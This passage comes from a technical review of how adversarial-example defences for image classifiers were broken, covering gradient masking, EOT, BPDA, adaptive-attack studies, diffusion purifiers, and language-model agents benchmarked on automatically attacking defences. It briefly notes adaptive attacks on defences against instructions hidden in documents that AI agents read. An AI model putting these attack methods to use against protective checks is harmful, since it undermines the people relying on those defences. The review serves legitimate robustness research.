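where $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, measured in the activity of one of the network's layers. The estimate is high when most of the $k$ neighbours are nearly as far away as the last one. Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial examples, which tend to lie just off the surface that natural images occupy. They computed LID at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results. On CIFAR-10 it gave a Carlini-Wagner example a higher score than a clean or noisy image 98.94 percent of the time.

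Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added a LID penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective. When the detector used a single layer, the attack failed on 95.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images and on every MNIST image. When the detector used all layers, the attack always failed. They concluded that an attacker gains nothing by including LID in the objective.

Athalye and colleagues attribute the same failure to the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on distance, so if it fails, the search must have got stuck. The gradient of LID is based on the image's current nearest neighbours, but as the image moves, other training images become its neighbours, and the old direction is no longer good.

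They therefore left LID out of the attack and ran it until the network misclassified each image with high confidence. This lowered accuracy to 2 percent at half the usual budget. The detector passed 97 percent of the adversarial images as harmless, compared with 98 percent of unaltered ones. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found that LID performed poorly when the attack's confidence varied and did not work on examples transferred from another network. A high LID may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks, like the border pixels that revealed earlier attacks on MNIST.

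### Random choices, and how EOT averages over them

The random-resizing defence enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who computes a gradient for one combination learns how to fool the classifier for that combination, but the defence will probably pick another.

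Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at all of them together. Let $L_t(x)$ be the loss when the defence makes the random choice $t$, which has probability $p(t)$. The attacker raises the average loss, $\sum_t p(t)\, L_t(x)$. The probabilities do not depend on $x$, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L_t(x)\big] = \nabla_x \sum_t p(t)\, L_t(x) = \sum_t p(t)\, \nabla_x L_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L_t(x)\big].$$

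(For continuous random choices an integral replaces the sum, and the same step holds if the loss is reasonably smooth.) The attacker can thus estimate the gradient of the average by running the defence $k$ times and averaging the gradients:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L_{t_i}(x).$$

This estimate is correct on average, and its random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the gradients from single runs scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. A single run then gives the wrong sign 37 percent of the time. Averaging 10 runs cuts this to 15 percent, and averaging 100 runs cuts it to 0.04 percent. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random choices but doesn't need to predict them.

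The inventors of random resizing had attacked it using a small, fixed set of patterns. This left accuracy at 32.8 percent, because the attack fitted those few patterns and failed on others. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. But EOT does not have to go through all 12,528 patterns, because a fresh random sample at each step is enough. EOT reduced accuracy to 0, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

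*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) puts the randomness inside the network. On each run, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off a random selection of units, mostly weakly active ones, and scales up the rest to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, and reduced accuracy to 9 percent at half the usual perturbation budget and 0 percent at the full budget.

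However, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that a mistake in the 2018 reimplementation of SAP had weakened the defence, and that the published attack did not work on a correct implementation of SAP. A new attack using BPDA still cut SAP's accuracy to 0.1 percent. SAP therefore remains broken, but for two years the evidence for this was wrong. They also warn that BPDA can make an attack weaker.

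### Purifiers and reparameterisation

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both try to turn an adversarial image back into a natural one before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is, and searches pixel by pixel for a highly probable image close to the input. Its inventors considered an attack through the whole process impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. But the purified image always stays close to the input, so the attacker can again replace the purification step with the identity function when computing gradients. BPDA lowered accuracy from the claimed 46 percent to 9 percent.

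Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then gives the classifier $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The inventors expected that the generator could not reproduce an adversarial change, so the search would remove it. The search runs many steps of gradient descent, and an attacker who tries to differentiate through all of them gets useless gradients.

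Reparameterisation avoids the search. Instead of changing the pixels of $x$, the attacker changes $z$ and minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier returns a wrong label. A perfect search would return an image $G(z)$ unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. The search thus drops out of the calculation, and the attacker only has to differentiate through the generator once.

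Athalye and colleagues found such an image in every case, at an average distance of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, and Defense-GAN would fail if its search were perfect. The actual search is imperfect and moves these images slightly, which is often enough to restore the right label. Attacking the real defence with BPDA left it with 55 percent accuracy. The researchers called Defense-GAN only partly broken and, in a conference talk, challenged others to break it.

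Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) solved it in a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also searched over $z$, but used EOT to average the loss over small random shifts of $G(z)$, so that the label would stay wrong under such shifts. Accuracy fell to 3 percent within the same budget. That budget is generous, since 0.0051 per pixel is a total $\ell_2$ distance of about 4, while fooling an undefended classifier takes 1.45 on average. But Defense-GAN's reported accuracy was 96 percent, and most of that was due to errors in its search.

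### The two defences that did not mask gradients

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of adversarial training or of cascade adversarial training. The cascade version first trains one network, creates adversarial examples for it with an iterative attack, and adds them to the training set of a second network. The second network also trains on one-step attacks against itself, which take little computation. The cascade version was much weaker than ordinary adversarial training. Its inventors had reported only 16 percent accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack at half the usual perturbation budget, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70 percent. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to adversarial training did not make it more robust.

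### How the inventors replied

Before publishing, Athalye and colleagues reproduced each paper's original results and shared their own findings with its authors. They included two of the replies in their paper. The researchers who proposed the input transformations said that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked, which is a different threat model that nobody had tested. Ma and colleagues said that they had intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Yet their paper describes the detector as robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack, so a reader could easily have taken it for a defence.

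The papers on PixelDefend and random resizing both dismissed stronger attacks because they required too much computation. Athalye and colleagues replied that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. A classifier is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. Most of their attacks needed little computation anyway, and the reparameterised attack on Defense-GAN took less than a minute per image.

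### Warning signs

Gradient masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can reach every point that a one-step attack can, and it corrects its direction on the way. If it does worse, the gradients are leading it astray.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack. If the gradient-based attack does worse, adversarial examples exist that the gradients fail to find.
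- Attacks without a budget do not always succeed. With no limit on the change, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so the true robust accuracy is zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes are a very inefficient way to fool a classifier, and a search with good gradients should easily beat them.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best attack cannot get worse.

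Some of these signs already appeared in the ICLR papers. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80 percent accuracy against its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67 percent against examples transferred from another network. An attack with no limit on distance succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against the strongest version of Defense-GAN. The attack on LID also had no distance limit, and LID's inventors took the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

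A badly set up attack, for example one with too few steps, can also produce these signs. The defence may then be sound, but the measured accuracy is still unreliable. Athalye and colleagues therefore advised authors to use hundreds or thousands of steps, to plot accuracy against the size of the change, and to try attacks that need no gradients. A defence may also combine masking with some real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests this is likely when accuracy is high under white-box attacks and only fair under black-box ones.

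The absence of the signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised a trend of treating the five signs as a complete test, especially for defences that add random noise to a network. They argued that the signs miss some cases of masking. For instance, a defence might weaken an iterative attack considerably but still leave it slightly stronger than a one-step attack, so comparing the two would not reveal the masking.

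A defence can also fail without masking gradients. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) examined two defences from a computer-vision conference held the same year. Unmodified PGD, run on the whole system including the defence, reduced the accuracy of one of them to 0.

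## Thirteen defences tested by their own authors, and whether attacks can be automated

After 2018 most inventors of defences also designed adaptive attacks to test them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined how good those tests were. They chose thirteen defences from the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to cover a range of ideas, and reported on every one. They circumvented all thirteen. They wrote that almost all the papers included adaptive attacks, but their case studies describe three that had none.

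The new attacks used only known techniques, such as PGD, BPDA, EOT and black-box attacks, so the teams that proposed the defences could have built most of them themselves. All but one of the teams replied to the results and acknowledged that the attacks worked. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for defences with comparable figures.

| Defence | Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Inventors' attacks | New attack |
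|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 8/255 | 13.1 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 |
| Fixed class centres | 0.031 | 24 | under 0.5 |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35 | 15 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50 | 32 |
| One detector per class | 8/255 | 30 | 11 |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 |

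### How the inventors' tests fell short

Some attacks had so many parts that they were too hard to optimise. One detector rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's output, or if PGD needs too many steps to change the label. Its inventors attacked it with a sum of four losses, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one loss would dominate the sum and the others would hardly affect the result. They instead made a confident adversarial example with PGD, then searched along the line back to the original image for a point near enough to the decision boundary for PGD to change its label quickly, but far enough away to withstand noise.

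Other tests left out part of the defence. One defence, meant for attackers who change only a few pixels, compresses each image and rebuilds it before classification. Its inventors attacked the classifier without the compression and then showed that compression restored the right labels. They claimed over 75 percent accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although earlier research had found that changing 25 can be enough to alter how a person reads a digit. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, they had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier.

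ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its inventors used BPDA to get past the reconstruction, but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions cut accuracy from 35 to 15 percent. Even without the deletions and the reconstruction, the researchers could not push the accuracy of the classifier inside ME-Net below 10 percent, so it had some robustness of its own. This surprised them, since nobody had trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

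A poorly chosen loss can direct an attack at the wrong goal. In one defence every class has its own detector, so an image that the classifier labels "dog" must also pass the dog detector. The original paper's attack first changed the label and then raised whichever wrong-class detector score was highest. If the classifier returned "dog" but the ship detector had the highest score, the attack kept raising the ship detector's score, although only the dog detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, which was not true of this loss. They instead chose one target class, made the classifier return it, and raised the score of that class's detector. Repeating this for each of the nine wrong classes and keeping the best result lowered accuracy from 30 to 11 percent.

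Ensemble diversity is another defence that looked strong because it was tested with too few attack steps. It trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that one change is less likely to fool them all. Its inventors tested it with PGD and two very similar attacks, each limited to 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. With 50 steps it fell to 20 percent, with 250 steps to 10, and with three attempts per image to 7. Adding an attack that starts from a badly distorted image the network already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original, brought accuracy to 5 percent, and a few repeats brought it to 0.

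The ensemble paper reported a score of 30.4 percent at a budget of 0.02, higher than the 27.8 percent of a leading adversarially trained network. This was a warning sign, but the inventors did not comment on it in the main text.

### k-Winners-Take-All and the jagged loss

Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All was designed to make gradients useless. An ordinary network passes each unit's output through a function that replaces negative values with zero. k-Winners-Take-All instead keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The version with the best reported results kept a tenth of the outputs.

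A layer of five units with $k = 1$ and outputs of 3.00, 2.98, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1 passes on 3.00 from the first unit and zeros from the rest. If a tiny change to the image lowers the first output to 2.99 and raises the second to 3.00, the layer passes on 3.00 from the second unit and zeros from the rest, so the next layer receives a very different input. The gradient computed before the change doesn't reflect this switch, because the second unit contributed nothing to the output then.

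The inventors reported 13.1 percent accuracy, or 50.0 percent with adversarial training. They tested one kind of black-box attack, which transfers adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, and called it the strongest kind. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely show that a claimed accuracy of 50 percent or less is too high.

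The researchers first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the inventors' 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1 percent to the input. A gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed, not the jumps the attacker needs to know about.

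Comparing the loss at points further apart takes the jumps into account. The attacker draws random noise $\delta_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma = 8/255$, both adds it to the image and subtracts it, and estimates the slope as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j.$$

If adding $\delta_j$ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the estimate moves towards $\delta_j$. Suppose the loss is 1 everywhere to the left of a jump and 2 everywhere to the right. The gradient is 0 on both sides, but comparing a point on the left with one on the right gives a difference of 1. (The formula printed in the 2020 paper averages gradients at the noisy images, which would miss the jumps. The surrounding text describes the method above.)

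The attack used 20,000 noisy images for each of 100 steps, or two million runs of the network for every image it attacked. It reduced accuracy to 0 percent without adversarial training and to 0.16 percent with it. A network with adversarial training alone still classifies about half of the images correctly, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of the benefit of that training. This is probably because the network had trained against a weak attack, as with thermometer encoding.

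### Matching the features of a clean image

Another of the thirteen defences is a detector that assumes noise affects adversarial examples more than natural images. Let $y$ be the class that the classifier predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector measures how far the lead of $y$ over $i$ drops, on average, when it adds random noise $\delta$:

$$D_i(x) = \big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big],$$

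where $z(x)_i$ is the logit of class $i$. It rejects the image if the drop exceeds a threshold for any $i$. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 5, but they show why standard attacks fail.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 30 | 10 |
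| Matched to a clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 |

PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead, and noise removes much of that lead. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change that works, so its images lie right at the decision boundary and noise pushes them back across. The defence's inventors also tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise. This keeps the wrong label stable under noise, but its lead without noise is still much too large.

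An attacker therefore needs an adversarial example whose lead and stability are both ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues obtained one by copying a natural image. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

within the usual budget of 8/255. The altered image $x'$ still looks like the original, but it produces nearly the same logits as the clean image $x_t$. A detector that looks only at logits then has little left to go on.

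The inventors had reported that the detector caught 71.4 percent of attacks. Images made by matching the logits fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17 percent of them. A more compute-intensive version of the detector, which used ten sources of noise, caught 10 percent. It did worse because each extra source could raise false alarms, so the inventors had to loosen the thresholds. The researchers then averaged the matching objective over the noise, so that $x'$ would behave like the clean image under noise too. The detector caught none of these images, so it rejected natural images more often than adversarial ones.

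The same idea works on any layer of a network. Another of the thirteen defences combined three networks, four scores and a detector, and ran on features taken from a standard image classifier. An attacker could ignore everything that came after those features and just match them to a clean image's features, which defeated the CIFAR-10 version every time. However, matching is much harder against adversarially trained networks, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the noise detector would work with such a network.

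### Mixup Inference and the wrong kind of averaging

Mixup Inference never shows the classifier the input alone. It blends the input $x$ with each of 15 randomly chosen images $s_k$ that the classifier assigns to other classes, and averages the logits:

$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} z(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k).$$

Blending shrinks the attacker's change to 60 percent of its size, so a shift of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255. The inventors also expected an adversarial change to work only near the image the attacker made it for, and blending moves the image a long way. An adversarially trained network scored 42.5 percent by itself. They reported that with blending it scored 63.4 percent against an attacker who ignored the defence and about 57 percent against an adaptive one.

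The two numbers were suspiciously close, since an attack that takes the defence into account should do much better. Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the source code. The adaptive attack ran PGD several times and then averaged the finished changes. If five runs move a pixel value by +8, −8, +8, −8 and +8, the average is +1.6, so most of the allowed change goes unused. Averaging changes that each failed is also unlikely to produce one that works.

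The researchers instead computed each gradient through the whole formula above, with new random images at every step, so that each step followed the average gradient over 15 blends. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9 percent, only 1.4 points above that of the network without the defence. They thought more steps or repeats would lower accuracy further, but stopped there because the attack took so much computation.

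### Searching for attacks automatically

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated and always require careful and appropriate tuning" to the defence. The designers of a fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, cannot know what tuning the next defence will require.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that most adaptive attacks combine a few reusable parts: a basic attack with its settings, a loss, and sometimes a change to the network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it. Their tool, A³, first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries many combinations of attacks and losses on a small set of images, keeps the best quarter, and tests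 those on more images.

A³ was clearly stronger than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, where it found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0 to 50.8 percent of the images. It reduced one detector's accuracy to 26.87 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for the best attack by the detector's inventors. To see whether the tool could replace an expert, Yao and colleagues removed the method that had broken k-Winners-Take-All from A³'s list. A³ still reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 2.31 percent, close to the 0.16 percent left by the expert attack. AutoAttack had already reduced it to 5.40 percent.

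Computing time also made a large difference. On another k-Winners-Take-All network, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy under A³ was 63.56 percent when each attack could run for at most 3 seconds per image, but 17.70 percent when the limit was 30 seconds. Someone who ran only the shorter search could easily have concluded that the network was robust.

Yao and colleagues claimed to have automated the trial and error of an adaptive attack, but left human experts to invent new kinds of attack. Their search could combine known parts in new ways but not analyse a defence's code to identify which part was missing.

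### Language models as attackers

Language-model agents can at least attempt to automate such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial examples within a fixed budget. The agent may also see the defence's paper, although this did not help in early trials. Carlini and his co-author Tramèr were among those who declared automation impossible in the 2020 study.

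The researchers started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. They spent a few hours on each and could run only 46, which gave 51 implementations because some papers had several. They added 24 exercises from an online course on attacking defences, which contain similar ideas in code written to be easy to follow. An agent breaks a defence if it pushes the classifier's accuracy below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

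None of the three language models tested broke a single defence when they had to write a whole attack at once, even with eight attempts. The researchers therefore divided the job into four steps: run the defence on an image, make the defence differentiable, try the one-step attack FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD. The agent could run code, read the errors and try again.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version of their paper published at the ICML conference, which included the newer Claude Opus 4. The table gives the percentage of defences broken, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from the earlier version.

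| Attacker | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Testing them only on the exercises would have missed most of this difference.

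Most failures on research code came before the agent had attacked anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Many defences altered the image with complicated custom code that the agent could not make differentiable. Sixteen defences used the first version of the TensorFlow library, and no model broke any of them, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

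Some failures did concern the attack itself. In one case the agent wrote a wrapper that gave a non-differentiable step an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues also found that the agent never identified the right fix when a defence had misleading gradients at the PGD stage. Tramèr and colleagues considered this part of the job impossible to automate.

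Six of the thirteen defences from 2020 are also in the benchmark, so the agents can be roughly compared with the human experts. In the earlier version of the benchmark paper, at least one agent broke k-Winners-Take-All, and at least one broke each of three implementations of Mixup Inference. No agent broke the other four defences. For example, the best agent reduced the accuracy of the error-correcting codes defence to 62.9 percent, while the experts had reduced it to under 5 percent. Attacks on all six defences were public before these models were trained, which may have helped the agents. But Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the paper describing the attack did not improve its success rate much.

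The percentages understate the agents' skill in one respect, because some of the defences in the benchmark are robust. Several are adversarially trained networks, and the best of these keep more than half of their ordinary accuracy under every known attack. When Yao and colleagues tested a network trained with one of the benchmark's methods, adversarial weight perturbation, it still had 60 percent accuracy. The best agent reduced the benchmark's version to 61 percent. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the agent may have come close to the network's true robust accuracy. Probably no attacker could score 100 percent.

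Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still quoted the scores from the earlier version of the paper. The published scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because all of the models tested are old by late 2026 and later ones are much better at working with large, messy programs, where most of the attacks failed.

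AI agents have also begun to invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revised and tested white-box attacks on language models, producing algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. The agents did the creative work that Yao and colleagues had left to experts, though on language models rather than image classifiers. Adaptive testing has also lowered the measured strength of many defences for language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) found this for attacks that hide instructions in the documents an AI agent reads, though some defences remained effective.

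The 2020 claim was right about fixed sets of attacks, which still miss defences that an expert can break. But it now looks too strong for automation in general. An agent can read the code, test an idea and change its plan, which is the tuning that, according to the claim, only people could do. By 2025, agents could do this for a minority of real defences.

### Automating the checks

Checking whether an attack is too weak is easier to automate than finding a better one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed planting adversarial examples in a defence to see whether the attack its inventors used finds them. For each test image, the test keeps the whole network except its last layer, then trains a new last layer to separate random points well inside the attacker's budget from random points at its edge. If the new layer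 separates them perfectly, each of the edge points is an adversarial example for the new classifier. An attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original defence.

The researchers also check that the test is hard enough by running a random search with about the same number of tries. If random guessing finds the planted examples, finding them is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Detectors need a second version of the test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector could pass the ordinary version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

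The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences, a different thirteen from those in the 2020 study, failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. A defence whose evaluation fails may still be robust, but its inventors have not shown it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since an attack might find the planted examples and still miss the real ones.

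Talluri combined automated screening with a large collection of attacks in a toolkit called Auto-ART. Before running slow attacks, the toolkit measures how well a network's inner features separate the classes, which takes about a thirtieth of the usual time. It also checks whether an attack has settled at a maximum of the loss within the budget, since a search that stalls elsewhere suggests gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 networks from a public ranking, 92 percent of the cases that the screen flagged had masked gradients. This figure does not show how many masked defences the screen missed. The feature measure may not work on other kinds of network, because the study that introduced it tested only convolutional ones.

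## Cleaning inputs with diffusion models

Diffusion models, the image generators that spread after 2020, revived the approach of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which purify an image before classifying it. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images a little at a time. It can turn pure noise into a new image, or turn a photograph with some added noise into a clean one that resembles the original. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used the second ability in DiffPure, a defence that works with any existing classifier. They reported 70.64 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, about five points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. In later tests, DiffPure scored between about 42 and 56 percent.

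### How DiffPure works

DiffPure handles each image in three steps:

1. It adds random noise. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the input $x_a$ becomes
$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon,$$
where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising time $t^*$ grows from 0 to 1.
2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each of many small steps, a network estimates the noise in the image, and the defence removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
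3. It gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10 the inventors chose $t^* = 0.1$, which is 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A budget of 8/255 is 0.06 on the same scale, so the noise is about five times larger than the attacker's biggest change to any pixel value. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the model is then meant to remove both. More noise masks the perturbation better but also erases more of the object in the picture. Accuracy on unaltered images therefore falls steadily as $t^*$ grows, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls.

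Nie and colleagues proved that the added noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. However, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this does not guarantee that a particular image will be classified correctly after purification. A second theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the original. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *ADBM* that this limit is always larger than the attacker's change, so it would hold even if the defence removed none of that change.

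### Why testing it takes so much computation

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through all the denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles. The steps together form a network thousands of layers deep, so gradients may vanish or explode. Ordinary software stores the output of every layer until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The noise also differs on every run.

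Averaging over runs (EOT) handles the randomness but multiplies the computation by the number of runs. For example, an attack with 200 PGD steps, 20 runs per PGD step and 100 denoising steps per run requires 400,000 forward passes through the diffusion network and as many backward passes.

Nie and colleagues attacked the whole defence, using the adjoint method to save memory. This method solves a second differential equation that recovers the intermediate images in reverse order and computes the gradient along the way, so the images don't have to be stored. The figure of 70.64 percent comes from AutoAttack with these gradients, averaged over 20 runs, on 512 randomly chosen test images.

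### The falling estimates

The adjoint method gives the exact gradient only if the numerical solver makes no errors. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided the solver. They removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which made the run short enough to compute its gradient in the ordinary way. This gradient only approximates that of the real defence, but PGD with EOT still reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84 percent, compared with 74.38 percent using adjoint gradients.

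Lee and Kim found the same problem in SODEF, another defence whose inventors had used the adjoint method. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76 percent with adjoint gradients but 49.28 percent with full gradients. The classifier scored 53.69 percent without SODEF, so the defence had made it less robust, though the adjoint gradients made it appear to help.

AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness. With Lee and Kim's gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found a bug in the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. This version accepted an image as adversarial after one wrong answer, even though the classifier might well get the same image right on the next run. They changed it to run each candidate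 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, which lowered DiffPure's score from 62.11 to 56.25 percent.

Kang and colleagues' attack, DiffAttack, saves memory by storing only the intermediate images. It then recomputes one denoising step at a time, takes the gradient through that step, and frees the memory before moving to the next. To cope with vanishing gradients, it also adds a loss term that pushes each partly denoised image away from the image that had the same amount of noise while noise was being added. This term applies at many steps, so part of the gradient has a shorter path back to the input.

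Liu et al. and Li et al. used a similar method called gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating some of the computation but still gives the exact gradient. The table shows their results and earlier ones for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The classifiers are two sizes of the same design, with 28 or 70 layers.

| Test | Gradients | Attack | Layers | Accuracy (%) |
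|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 runs averaged | 28 | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | shortened run | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | 28 | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues | one step at a time | DiffAttack | 28 | 46.88 |
| Kang and colleagues | one step at a time | DiffAttack | 70 | 45.31 |
| Liu and colleagues | exact | PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs | 28 | 55.96 |
| Liu and colleagues | exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | 28 | 48.93 |
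| Li and colleagues | exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | 70 | 45.83 |
| Li and colleagues, five denoising steps | exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | 70 | 42.2 |

These figures are not directly comparable. Besides the differences in the table, Liu and colleagues attacked the first 1,024 test images, whereas Li and colleagues drew 512 at random, which alone gives a sampling error of about two points. The version with five denoising steps also adds no fresh noise during denoising. But DiffPure's accuracy fell below 50 percent in every test with 200 PGD steps. In Li and colleagues' comparison, four adversarially trained networks kept 64 to 71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. They therefore ranked above DiffPure, the reverse of what DiffPure's inventors reported.

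Estimates of accuracy under attack fell further for GDMP, another purifier from 2022. At each denoising step, GDMP pulls the image towards the input to preserve the input's content. Its inventors claimed 90.10 percent. Liu and colleagues found 40.97 percent with exact gradients, 20 PGD steps and 10 runs, and Lee and Kim found 24.06 percent with their shortened run. The stronger attack probably explains only part of this gap, since more steps and runs lowered DiffPure's accuracy by just seven points. Nguyen and colleagues blame GDMP's low robustness on the pull towards the input, which can restore the perturbation if the input is adversarial, but Liu and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy without the pull, 40.82 percent.

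### Why the identity function is a poor stand-in

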